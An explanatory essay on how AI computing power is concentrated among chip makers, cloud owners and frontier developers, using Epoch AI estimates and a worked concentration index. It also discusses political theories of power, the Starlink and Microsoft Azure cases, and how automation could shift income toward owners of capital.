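# Concentrated Computing Power, Democratic Control and Human Agency

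## Computing power and who holds it

A few companies and a few states own most of the computers that train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These machines are expensive and slow to replace, so their owners have a say in who can build AI systems and on what terms. Scholars of politics, law and philosophy disagree about what kind of power this is, how much wealth and political influence it brings, and how much it limits everyone else. Much of the disagreement depends on facts about who paid for the machines, who uses them and which governments have authority over them.

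Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters. During training, computers repeatedly pass examples through the model, measure how far off the output is, and adjust the parameters slightly. Running the finished model, which is called inference, means multiplying and adding through those numbers again for every fragment of text. The arithmetic is simple, but there is so much of it that the most ambitious projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of chips working together, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Models still need compute after training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT,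 used roughly half of its 2025 compute to serve about a billion users and the other half for research and training.

### From chip design to AI developer

Nvidia is the largest designer of AI chips, and Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei also design their own. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, by the think tank IAPS, a leading chip takes a year or longer to design, and Nvidia and AMD each employ tens of thousands of people. Most designers outsource manufacturing to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. Huawei is the exception because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC. TSMC joins each processor to high-bandwidth memory, a fast and costly component that comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. All these factories depend on equipment makers, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds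 the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns onto silicon.

Finished chips go into servers, and servers go into data centres, where electricity is often scarce. One chip at full load draws about as much power as a microwave oven. By late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a capacity in the tens of gigawatts, which Epoch AI compares to the peak demand of New York State. The owner of a data centre can use the chips or rent them out, which is the cloud business. The chain ends with the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, whether or not they own any chips. The five that matter most here are OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and SpaceXAI (formerly Elon Musk's xAI and now part of SpaceX).

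The supply chain for AI computing is most concentrated in chip design and fabrication, far upstream of the AI models. Nvidia designed the chips behind more than 66% of the AI computing capacity in use in late 2025, and TSMC fabricated those chips and most of the rest. But once Nvidia has sold a chip, someone else decides what it is used for.

### Owners, users and laws

Colossus 1 is a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that xAI built for itself. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of it, along with part of the newer Colossus 2, to Anthropic, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). SpaceX owns Colossus 1, Anthropic uses its compute, and authorities in Tennessee and Washington can regulate the site. People who say a company "has" a certain amount of compute often switch between these kinds of control without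 noticing, and the figures differ a lot.

To add up the computing power of different types of chip, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, named after a chip Nvidia released in 2022. It takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divides it by the H100's figure (about 1,979 trillion), and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure is based on chips' specifications, and their actual performance varies with the task.

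Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024, Epoch AI estimates. They are known as hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres, though some counts leave Oracle out. Google alone had computing power equal to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together had just over 5%.

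There is no public register of chips, so Epoch AI estimates these numbers from company accounts. It divides the revenue that chip sellers report by an average price per chip to get total volumes, then splits Nvidia's sales among the buyers. Nvidia has told investors several times that its biggest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and analysts at Bloomberg and Omdia have estimated each customer's share. For 2024, the estimates average 21% for Microsoft, 11% for Meta and 8% each for Amazon and Google. Epoch AI checks the shares against capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have taken a shrinking part of Meta's budget in a year when Meta was spending heavily on AI. That seemed wrong, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. Chips that Google and Amazon designed for themselves are counted as theirs. A simulation then varies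 the uncertain inputs within plausible limits, and the headline figure is the median result. The combined share of the five companies is probably more reliable than the split among them, because Nvidia's own statements constrain the total, while the split depends on analysts' estimates.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* has several limitations. It assigns ownership informally, and some data centres that it credits to one company partly belong to a developer or outside investors. Chip sellers record revenue when hardware ships to a server assembler, so a chip can be counted months before anyone switches it on. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). The 71% figure runs only to the end of 2025, because data for early 2026 were not final when Epoch AI calculated it.

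The picture by use looks quite different. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three heaviest users, own almost none of the hardware they run on. OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI gives these figures for December 2025:

| Developer | Compute in use (median, H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
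| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The evidence behind the rows is uneven. OpenAI disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres (1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025), which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts into a number of chips using the mix of models Nvidia was selling at the time. A second calculation, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill, gives a similar figure of 1.64 million. The main input for Anthropic is a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, and OpenAI is not a neutral source on a rival's capacity. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because Google and Meta do not publish how they divide their chips between frontier AI, advertising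 systems and (in Google's case) cloud customers. OpenAI's lead over DeepMind in the table could easily be an artefact of the estimates.

The table's estimates of computing use were still Epoch AI's latest in late November 2026, though they describe use nearly a year earlier. More recent figures are available for spending. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing and related infrastructure from July to September 2026. In all of 2025, it paid about $6.8 billion for cloud compute. Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, so the gap between the two companies has probably narrowed since the table's date.

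Legal authority over computing power does not match either list. A government can give orders about data centres on its territory and to companies headquartered there, and it can use export controls to regulate chips that have already left the country. A Chinese firm that rents American-designed chips in a third country therefore has to consider the rules of three governments. In the spring of 2026, US rules generally permitted such rentals, according to Epoch AI's work on chip smuggling. Since 19 November 2026, a new US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026). Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States.

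### A concentration index, worked through

Competition lawyers use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index as a standard measure of market concentration. It is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares, so a market with a single firm scores 10,000, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines*. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight.

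Suppose that the five developers in the table were the entire market for AI compute. Together they used 6,127,000 H100-equivalents, which makes their shares 28.4%, 25.8%, 19.4%, 16.3% and 10.0%. Squaring each share before rounding gives

809 + 668 + 377 + 264 + 101 ≈ 2,220.

That is about the score of a market with four and a half firms of equal size.

The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) use the index to assess mergers between competitors. Under their 2010 guidelines, a score between 1,500 and 2,500 meant a "moderately concentrated" market, and the agencies presumed a merger harmful only if it left the index above 2,500 and raised it by more than 200. The 2023 guidelines lowered these thresholds to 1,800 (Congressional Research Service, 2024) and 100 (JD Supra). The second Trump administration kept the 2023 guidelines, according to The Global Legal Post, and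 *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (Brown, 2026) reported that the FTC was applying them to AI mergers.

The presumption applies only to mergers, so a score of 2,220 is not illegal in itself, and a market can stay above 1,800 for decades without triggering the presumption. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares. Merging the two smallest firms in the example, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI, would add about 326 points and bring the index to roughly 2,545. Any other pair would add more, so the agencies would presume any merger among the five firms in this imagined market unlawful.

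The problem with this calculation is that it treats the five firms as the whole market. Five firms of equal size would score 2,000 (five times 20 squared), which is the lowest possible score for five firms, so that assumption alone puts the result above the 1,800 threshold. Epoch AI's data add only 220 points to that minimum.

The five are far from the whole market. By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that between 12 and 16 million of these were probably running, depending on how long chips take to install. The rest of the world's compute goes to smaller developers, people running downloaded models, image and video generation, biology, robotics, and the systems that pick posts and advertisements on platforms such as Instagram. If 16 million were running, the five used about 38% of the total, and the squares of their percentage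 shares add up to about 330. If 12 million were running, the sum is about 580. Including other users would raise either sum, but only slightly if they are many and small.

Measuring concentration by owner gives a third result. If Google holds 25% and the other four hyperscalers hold 46% between them, the index is lowest, at about 1,150, when those four have equal shares. It cannot go much above 1,700 as long as these are the five largest owners and Google is the largest. So even with five companies holding 71%, the index also stays below the agencies' threshold, though not by a comfortable margin.

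The right count depends on the question. The world total overstates how many chips are available to train a leading model this year, since most of the other chips are in use or under contract. Counting only five firms is much too narrow for judging who could train one if chips changed hands. All three counts also leave out the ties between firms. Google, for example, competes with Anthropic but also rents chips to it and guarantees part of the borrowing for its data centres.

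The gap between the narrow and the wide count may close. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and both were growing faster than the total. In a deliberately naive projection by Epoch AI, two companies with a 20% share quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples. They reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. This is not a forecast, and in the same analysis Epoch AI suggests that the companies' growth may well slow to the pace of chip production before then.

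### Why compute concentrates, and what pulls the other way

Training is a fixed cost that a developer pays before it has any customers, and it is the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models. A rival with a tenth of the customers could save on running costs, but it would need roughly the same training budget to match the model. Entering the market has also become much more expensive. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that systems with more than 10,000 chips were rare in 2019, and that xAI's Colossus had 200,000 by 2024. At the H100's release price of $34,000, that many chips would cost $6.8 billion, excluding buildings and power lines. Since Colossus opened, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every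 seven months, according to Epoch AI.

Few companies can raise money on this scale. The hyperscalers' capital spending reached $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was on track for $770 billion over the year and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that, as of June 2026, their combined capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter. Even they would then have to borrow or draw on reserves.

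Money does not guarantee access to chips, though. The computing capacity that the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's latest figures, but demand has grown faster. Epoch AI roughly estimates that in mid-2026 the world's capacity to serve AI text was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of that year. High-bandwidth memory was perhaps the tightest bottleneck in late 2025, and new memory plants take time to build.

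When computing capacity is scarce, developers that sign contracts early have an advantage. *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, which invested another $5 billion in Anthropic as part of the same deal. Such contracts secure a developer's supply, but they also take capacity off the market for years and leave later buyers to compete for the rest.

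Yet newcomers do get in, and Anthropic is the best example. It had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, and lenders have since put up nearly $50 billion in debt. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the deals. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company that exists only to buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments service the debt, and if Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of the loss. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest portion, which Broadcom backs, but wanted 8.5% on the portion it doesn't back (some of that difference reflects who gets repaid first). Separate loans of about $15.2 billion pay for five data centres, where Google backs the rent. A young company can therefore reach the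 frontier without owning chips or having the cash to buy them, but it helps a great deal if a much larger company that profits from the chips is willing to back its financing.

New owners have also appeared. xAI set up one of the world's largest data centres from scratch, and CoreWeave built a business renting out Nvidia chips. Nvidia told investors that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter that ended in January 2026, and Epoch AI cut its estimate of the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's sales for that quarter to 53%. One quarter is weak evidence that computing power is shifting away from the hyperscalers, especially since Google and Amazon also install their own chips, which Nvidia's sales don't include.

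The falling price of computation gives latecomers only limited help. Nvidia's H100 chip cost six times as much as its 2016 flagship but delivered seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Performance per dollar has roughly doubled every two and a half years, or grown about 32% a year, while OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Many more companies can now afford to build last year's model, but the cost of building the newest one keeps rising.

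The strongest counterweight may be open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with enough compute can download and run. Users avoid the largest fixed cost, training, because someone else has already paid for it. In June 2026 Epoch AI put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones on its general capability index, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated the gap at about three months using a different set of scores. Epoch AI found a longer lag in cybersecurity, six to seven months in October 2026. A business that wants to summarise contracts can tolerate any of these delays, but it still has to own or rent chips to run the model. The biggest providers of rented chips are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which offer open-weight models on their clouds.

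## What kind of power control over computing gives

A company that owns a hundred thousand AI chips can train a large model with them, but that doesn't necessarily mean it can make anyone else do anything. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974, later expanded), the political theorist Steven Lukes warns against the "vehicle fallacy", which is mistaking the means of power, such as wealth or weapons, for power itself. The United States had military superiority in Vietnam but could not use it to get the result it wanted. Lukes also describes an "exercise fallacy", which is counting power only when someone visibly uses it. A judge who can impose a death sentence has more power than one who can't, even in a year when the first judge imposes none.

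Philosophers often separate "power to", which is roughly ability, from "power over", which is a relation between people. Chips supply ability. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) points out that the abilities AI adds go mostly to people who are already advantaged, and treats this as a question of fair distribution. Power over someone raises different questions, such as how much of that person's life it affects.

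The political scientist Keith Dowding replies that equating power with resources is not a fallacy if the resources are measured relative to what other people have. This suits compute well, because a cluster that leads the field one year can be small by comparison a few years later. But a relative measure shows only how far ahead an owner is, not whether anyone depends on that owner.

### Winning, setting the agenda and shaping wants

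In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Max Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out their own will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. Power therefore comes in degrees, and control of servers can count as much as control of soldiers if it gets results. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs) adapts the definition for AI, describing power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, "including over the resistance of others". The word "including" makes this slightly broader than Weber's definition, since it also covers actors who get their way because nobody objects.

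The political scientist Robert Dahl looked for such power in New Haven by going through the city's decisions one by one. He recorded who had proposed the winning option, who had vetoed a proposal and who had lost, and ranked people by their share of the wins. Lukes, who takes this study as his starting point, calls this approach the one-dimensional view of power because it covers only open conflicts over decisions.

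Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected to Dahl's view that people also exercise power by keeping matters off the agenda. Suppose a start-up rents its chips from Google and drops a plan for a rival search engine because it fears losing the contract. Dahl's method would record no exercise of power because Google made no decision about the start-up, even though Google's position led the start-up to drop its plan. Lukes calls Bachrach and Baratz's view two-dimensional and adds a third dimension, the shaping of what people believe and want so that they accept an arrangement that works against their interests and no conflict arises.

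That last idea is the hardest to test. Nelson Polsby, a colleague of Dahl's, objected that if analysts may overrule people about their own interests, no evidence can count against the analysts' theory. Lukes accepts part of the burden of proof and recommends looking for observable mechanisms and ways to prove the claim false. AI might make the mechanism easier to observe, since researchers can compare a chatbot's answers before and after its maker changes its instructions. They would still have to show that users' beliefs changed and that the change was bad for the users, which is partly a value judgement.

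### Power over users, between users and through society

In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), Lazar draws on this debate to define power, with technology in mind, as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes (their beliefs and desires). A bank's automated loan decision changes an applicant's prospects. An image generator that refuses to draw a celebrity's face removes an option, and a search engine's summary of an election may change what a reader believes. Lazar focuses mainly on "algorithmic intermediaries", the systems through which people now deal with one another, such as social media, search engines and chatbots.

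Developers of these systems have power over the people who use them. Lazar's main AI example is the training that makes chatbots refuse harmful requests. In one common method, a copy of the model compares pairs of answers against written principles. The developer uses those comparisons to build a scoring model, then trains the chatbot to favour answers that score well. AI companies call this aligning the model, but Lazar argues that its real target is the user, who might want bomb-making instructions and now can't get them from that chatbot.

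Lazar also argues that the model itself exercises power here, because the written principles overlap and conflict, and the model largely determines how they are applied. On this account, an AI system very likely has power over people if it can substantially affect them, could do otherwise and is not under someone else's effective control. It need not be conscious or morally responsible. The condition about control is open to dispute, because a company that can retrain or withdraw a model has a good deal of control over it, even though it can't foresee each answer.

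AI systems also change the power that users have over each other. An employer can set Microsoft's office software to scan staff messages for breaches of the rules. Microsoft supplies the tool, but the employer holds most of the power over the staff. Over time, the systems also alter society's habits and institutions, which Lazar calls power "through" them. When chatbots could suddenly write passable essays, teachers found that familiar ways of assessing students no longer worked, an effect OpenAI presumably did not intend.

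Lazar also distinguishes extrinsic from intermediary power, and this distinction matters more for computing. Extrinsic power sets the conditions of a relationship from outside, while intermediary power works inside the relationship. A chatbot company uses extrinsic power when it bans a certain use in its terms of service and closes the accounts of people who break the rule. Users can still disobey and risk losing their accounts. If the company instead trains the model to refuse, it uses intermediary power, and users can't choose to disobey unless they find a way around the training.

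Go-betweens have long held power. Lazar's literary example is Iago in *Othello*, who could manipulate only a few people at a time. Laws and languages reach millions, but no single person can rewrite them at will. Algorithmic systems reach as many people as a law does, and one person can change them quickly. Lazar cites as an example Mark Zuckerberg's decision to alter Facebook's News Feed so that it spread less politically polarising material.

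Lazar judges how serious a case of power is by its degree (how large and reliable the effects are), its scope (how much of a person's life they touch) and its concentration (how many people one holder affects). A very small degree of power can matter if it is concentrated enough. Suppose ten million voters are evenly split, and the maker of a chatbot can make each of them 0.2 percentage points more likely to vote for one party. No voter would notice, but on average 20,000 votes would change sides and that party would win by about 40,000.

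### Infrastructural power

The sociologist Michael Mann introduced the term "infrastructural power" in 1984 for a state's capacity to carry out its policies across its whole territory, for example by taxing incomes at source. He contrasted it with despotic power, rulers' ability to impose their will on society without its cooperation. An emperor might be able to have a courtier killed on a whim but have no means of taxing every villager's income.

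Legal scholars have since used the term for private companies, and here the meaning shifts. Infrastructural power in this newer sense comes from controlling a system that other people need in order to act. K. Sabeel Rahman (2018), in *Regulating Informational Infrastructure*, argues that Google, Facebook and Amazon are effectively privately run infrastructure and divides their power into three types. Rahman's essay *The New Octopus* explains each of them with examples:

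- **Transmission power** is control over the flow of goods or data. Amazon's warehouses and deliveries give it a hold over merchants much like the one nineteenth-century railways had over farmers and factories.
- **Gatekeeping power** is control of the way in to something the company doesn't own. Google doesn't own the web, but a change to its search rankings can ruin a publisher.
- **Scoring power** belongs to whoever rates people or things for others to act on, such as a firm whose software predicts which job applicants will quit.

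A single dispute can involve more than one type of power. Srivastava's *Algorithmic Governance and the International Politics of Big Tech* describes how Amazon, Apple and Google all cut off Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. Apple and Google removed it from their app stores, which is gatekeeping, while Amazon stopped hosting it. Parler needed both the hosting and the stores, so either decision alone would have hurt it.

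### From chips to applications

Rahman was writing about shops, search engines and social media, so fitting these terms to the AI supply chain takes some judgement. Roughly, the powers fall out like this:

| Layer | What the holder can do to others | Type of infrastructural power | Extrinsic or intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Choose who gets scarce chips, when and at what price | Gatekeeping, until the sale | Extrinsic |
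| Cloud owner | Refuse, suspend or reprice service; set rules of use | Transmission | Mostly extrinsic |
| Model developer | Shape what the model does for users; cut off businesses built on it | Gatekeeping, sometimes scoring | Both |
| Application provider | Rank people; choose what users see | Gatekeeping and scoring | Mostly intermediary |

Chip makers have the largest market shares. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia took 83% of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026. While demand exceeds supply, Nvidia has power over cloud companies and developers because it decides who is served first. That power would shrink in a glut. Nvidia's largest customers also have some power over Nvidia, because it depends on their orders and some of them design their own chips. After a sale, Nvidia keeps some influence because it provides software updates and buyers want more chips,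 but it doesn't choose what the chips compute.

Stead and Hobbs also write that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global AI compute. Epoch AI's ownership estimates imply a smaller share, so the figure may instead describe the market for rented computing.

A cloud owner can turn a customer away or switch a service off, but it usually doesn't read or edit what the customer's programs are doing. Lazar includes cloud services among the algorithmic intermediaries, but is mainly concerned with systems that adapt to the people using them, while a rented server generally just runs what the customer puts on it.

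Model developers have a finer kind of control, even if they own no chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware, yet they decide what their chatbots will help a very large number of people do. A developer that releases an open-weight model gives up much of this control. Its training choices still shape how the model behaves at first, but it can't withdraw copies that people have downloaded, and users with enough skill can retrain them.

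At the application layer, power is often narrow in scope but high in degree. A firm that sells hiring software affects only an applicant's job search, but it may decide whether a human ever reads the application. The firm probably depends on other companies for its model and cloud, and the applicant may never have heard of any of these companies.

Owning chips gives a company little power over others unless they need the chips, can't replace them in time, and have no contract or law that obliges the owner to keep serving them. SpaceX's power over Anthropic, its tenant at the Colossus 1 data centre, depends on how soon SpaceX may end the lease and how quickly Anthropic could move its work elsewhere. Anthropic has some power in return, because SpaceX would lose a tenant that pays billions of dollars a year if the lease ended.

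### Two suppliers that restricted a service

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is a clear case of a company controlling something its customer could not replace, though it is not an AI system. Ukraine's army came to rely on it after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. That September, Ukrainian forces wanted coverage near Crimea to guide sea drones against the Russian fleet, and Elon Musk refused. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had ordered the coverage switched off, but later corrected this to say that there had been no coverage there and Musk had declined to switch it on. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had also ordered a shutdown in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in 2022, and that troops lost their connections. SpaceX disputed the report.

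The correction matters for judging Musk's conduct, but much less for judging his power. Lukes argues that power doesn't require a positive act, and someone who can decide a battle by not acting has a great deal of power. In Weber's terms, Musk's will prevailed over the resistance of a government at war. The power was extrinsic, since SpaceX set the area in which Ukrainian soldiers could communicate but didn't alter what they wrote. It also didn't come from owning the equipment on the ground. Ukrainian soldiers held the terminals, and foreign governments had paid for many of them, but the terminals were useless without SpaceX's network.

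In August 2025 *The Guardian*, with the magazines *+972* and *Local Call*, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of enormous numbers of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft, whose terms of service forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, opened a review. In September it said that it had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft continued other work for the Israeli military.

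The recordings gave the unit power over the people it listened to, and Microsoft's servers helped make that possible, much as office software helps an employer watch its staff. The servers also added to Israel's infrastructural power in Mann's sense, its capacity to carry out policy in territory under its control. But that capacity depended on a private company's system, so Microsoft held infrastructural power, in the newer sense, over a unit of a foreign army.

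Microsoft's power was limited, though. The company said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data, and it acted only after journalists had published what they knew. According to *The Guardian*, the unit moved the recordings out within days of the first report and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft could control what happened on its own machines but could not stop the surveillance. Ukraine's satellite supplier did much the same thing as Microsoft, but the effect was different, mostly because Ukraine had no other satellite network of comparable reach to move to.

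### Is this only market success?

A sceptic might say that "power" is a loaded word for selling something people want. On this view, Amazon, Microsoft and Google attracted customers by building good data centres, the customers agreed to the terms, and those who dislike them can go elsewhere. If a seller abuses its position, competition law already has the concept of market power. The OECD's *The Evolving Concept of Market Power in the Digital Economy* (2022) defines this as a firm's ability to keep prices above a competitive level, or quality below it.

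Lukes warns of a "paranoid fallacy", the assumption that whenever people lack power, somebody powerful must have arranged it. A university laboratory that can't afford chips in a shortage may be facing the combined result of thousands of uncoordinated purchases. On Lukes's account, it makes sense to speak of power when an identifiable person or group could have changed the outcome by acting differently. A chip maker that could have reserved a small share for universities might meet that condition, but a high market price by itself does not.

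But someone can have power without having cheated to get it or using it badly. Lukes concedes that his original definition was mistaken on this point, because people can also be powerful by advancing the interests of others. A company may win its customers fairly and gain power over them by doing so. Theories of domination address whether power can be wrong even when its holder uses it well, and Lazar sets separate standards for when power is justified.

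The competition lawyer's concept also doesn't fit either case, because neither dispute was about price or quality. SpaceX limited where a customer could fight, and Microsoft gave up revenue to enforce a rule about surveillance. These decisions are more like a regulator's, and *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* makes the same comparison for dominant platforms, which set marketplace rules for millions of dependent merchants and developers. Zuckerberg has said that Facebook is in many ways "more like a government than a traditional company". Brookings' *Utilities for Democracy* takes the remark seriously and argues that such companies' algorithmic infrastructure concentrates social and political power as well as economic power.

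The sceptic's best point is that some customers can easily leave. A business that runs an open-weight model on rented chips can probably switch cloud providers with some inconvenience, in which case the provider has little power over it, however large its market share. Leaving is much harder for a company whose product depends on one developer's model, or for an army in the middle of an offensive. The difference depends on how long a replacement would take and how much harm the customer would suffer in the meantime, which market share doesn't measure.

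## How computing power becomes wealth and political influence

Owners of computing power can get rich from it and spend some of the money on politics, without ever refusing anyone service. The worry about this usually takes the form of a chain of claims:

1. AI raises the share of income that goes to owners of capital (machines, software, buildings and other productive property) and lowers the share that goes to workers.
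2. A small group owns the kinds of capital that AI makes more valuable.
3. Wealth buys political influence.
4. So citizens' opportunities to influence collective decisions become less equal.

The links from computing power to wealth and from wealth to political influence can each fail separately. If every citizen owned an equal share of the machines, capital could take most of national income without making anyone richer than their neighbours. A country's officials might also ignore the wishes of enormously rich people.

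### Capital's share of income

Economists often study the first claim with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function, which relates output Y to capital K and labour L:

Y = [a × K^r + (1 − a) × L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight a reflects how much capital matters in production. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms replace workers with equipment. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using about 20% more equipment per worker, σ is about 2. When σ is 1, r is zero, so economists use the limit of the formula, K^a × L^(1 − a).

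In a competitive market, a unit of capital earns what one more unit would add to output, which works out as a × K^(r − 1) × Y^(1 − r). Multiplying by K and dividing by Y gives capital's share of income:

share = a × k^r / (a × k^r + 1 − a)

Here k is capital per worker, in units that make it 1 at the start. Suppose a is 0.4, so that capital begins with 40% of income, and capital per worker then rises tenfold. If σ is 2, r is 0.5 and k^r is about 3.16, so capital's share becomes 1.26 / (1.26 + 0.6), or about 68%. The same steps give the other rows:

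| Elasticity of substitution | Capital's share after the rise | Output per worker | Pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 1.6 times the start | 2.4 times |
| 1 | 40% | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 68% | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |

Pay rises in every row because each worker has more equipment. The owners' total income varies much more. It rises almost sixfold with an elasticity of 2, but falls by three-quarters with an elasticity of 0.5, even though they own ten times as much. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel compare the second outcome to a desert where the oasis owners all dig new wells until water is nearly worthless.

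Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that the fortunes of the rich tend to outgrow everyone else's unless wars or taxes intervene. In their essay on his argument, Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, say they think he was wrong about the past but would be right if AI and robots could do all the work. Capital's share of income in developed countries has stayed between 20% and 40%, and a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. As long as tools need workers, extra tools add little once each worker has enough. Such machines would stay useful however many there were, and the share of income going to their owners would approach 100%.

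The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but not that the share must approach 100%. In the formula above, with an elasticity of 2, capital per worker would have to grow about 22,000-fold before owners took 99% of income. Investors would keep building only while the return, after wear and obsolescence, exceeded what they required to delay spending, which Albrecht puts at perhaps 3–5% a year. Rapid progress in AI also makes machines obsolete sooner, which raises the return investors need before those losses. Capital's share could therefore settle at 60% or 70%. Albrecht treats perfect substitution between machines and people as a separate route to a zero labour share, but even then, a tenfold rise in capital per worker takes capital's share only to 87% in the formula, and any further increase depends on more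 accumulation.

Another critic, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, points out in *Dos Capital* that the essay assumes a stable world in which heirs keep their property and the universe continues to support human life. Trammell's follow-up, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought), notes that labour's share of income falls toward zero in every standard model once automation is advanced enough. Its title raises a possible exception, that people might spend more on human work as they get richer because they want a person to teach their children or play at their wedding.

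The political argument holds even if capital's share of income rises much less than in the extreme case. A rise from 40% to 60% would move a fifth of national income from workers to owners. Whether AI will cause such a shift depends mainly on whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor rises above 1. The old estimates can't settle that question, because they come from economies in which machines needed people to run them.

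### Who owns the capital

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the US coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares. Houses make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of the population, and a cheap house gains very little from automation.

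Trammell and Patel also worry that the best investments are closed to ordinary savers. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel gave the example of the sultan of Oman, who could invest in xAI while a worker with a pension account could not. That example is now out of date because xAI's parent, SpaceX, went public in June 2026, and Anthropic followed on 19 November. But small investors could buy in only after most of the growth had happened.

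Anthropic's initial public offering shows in unusual detail who profits from a frontier developer. The company sold shares at $83 and raised $81.3 billion, the most on record. *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) reports the financier Steven Rattner's calculation that about 5,300 founders and employees held stakes worth $433 billion at the end of the first day. The 45 million households in the bottom third of the US wealth distribution had a combined net worth of $432 billion. The shares fell 8.5% the next day, which took the value of the stakes below that total. The comparison is a little unfair because many poorer households have debts that cancel out what they own, so their combined net worth would look small beside almost any large fortune. Federal Reserve data for the second quarter of 2026 are a better guide to the whole country. The richest 1% held 32.5% of household wealth, the highest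 share since the series began in 1989, and the bottom half held 2.3%.

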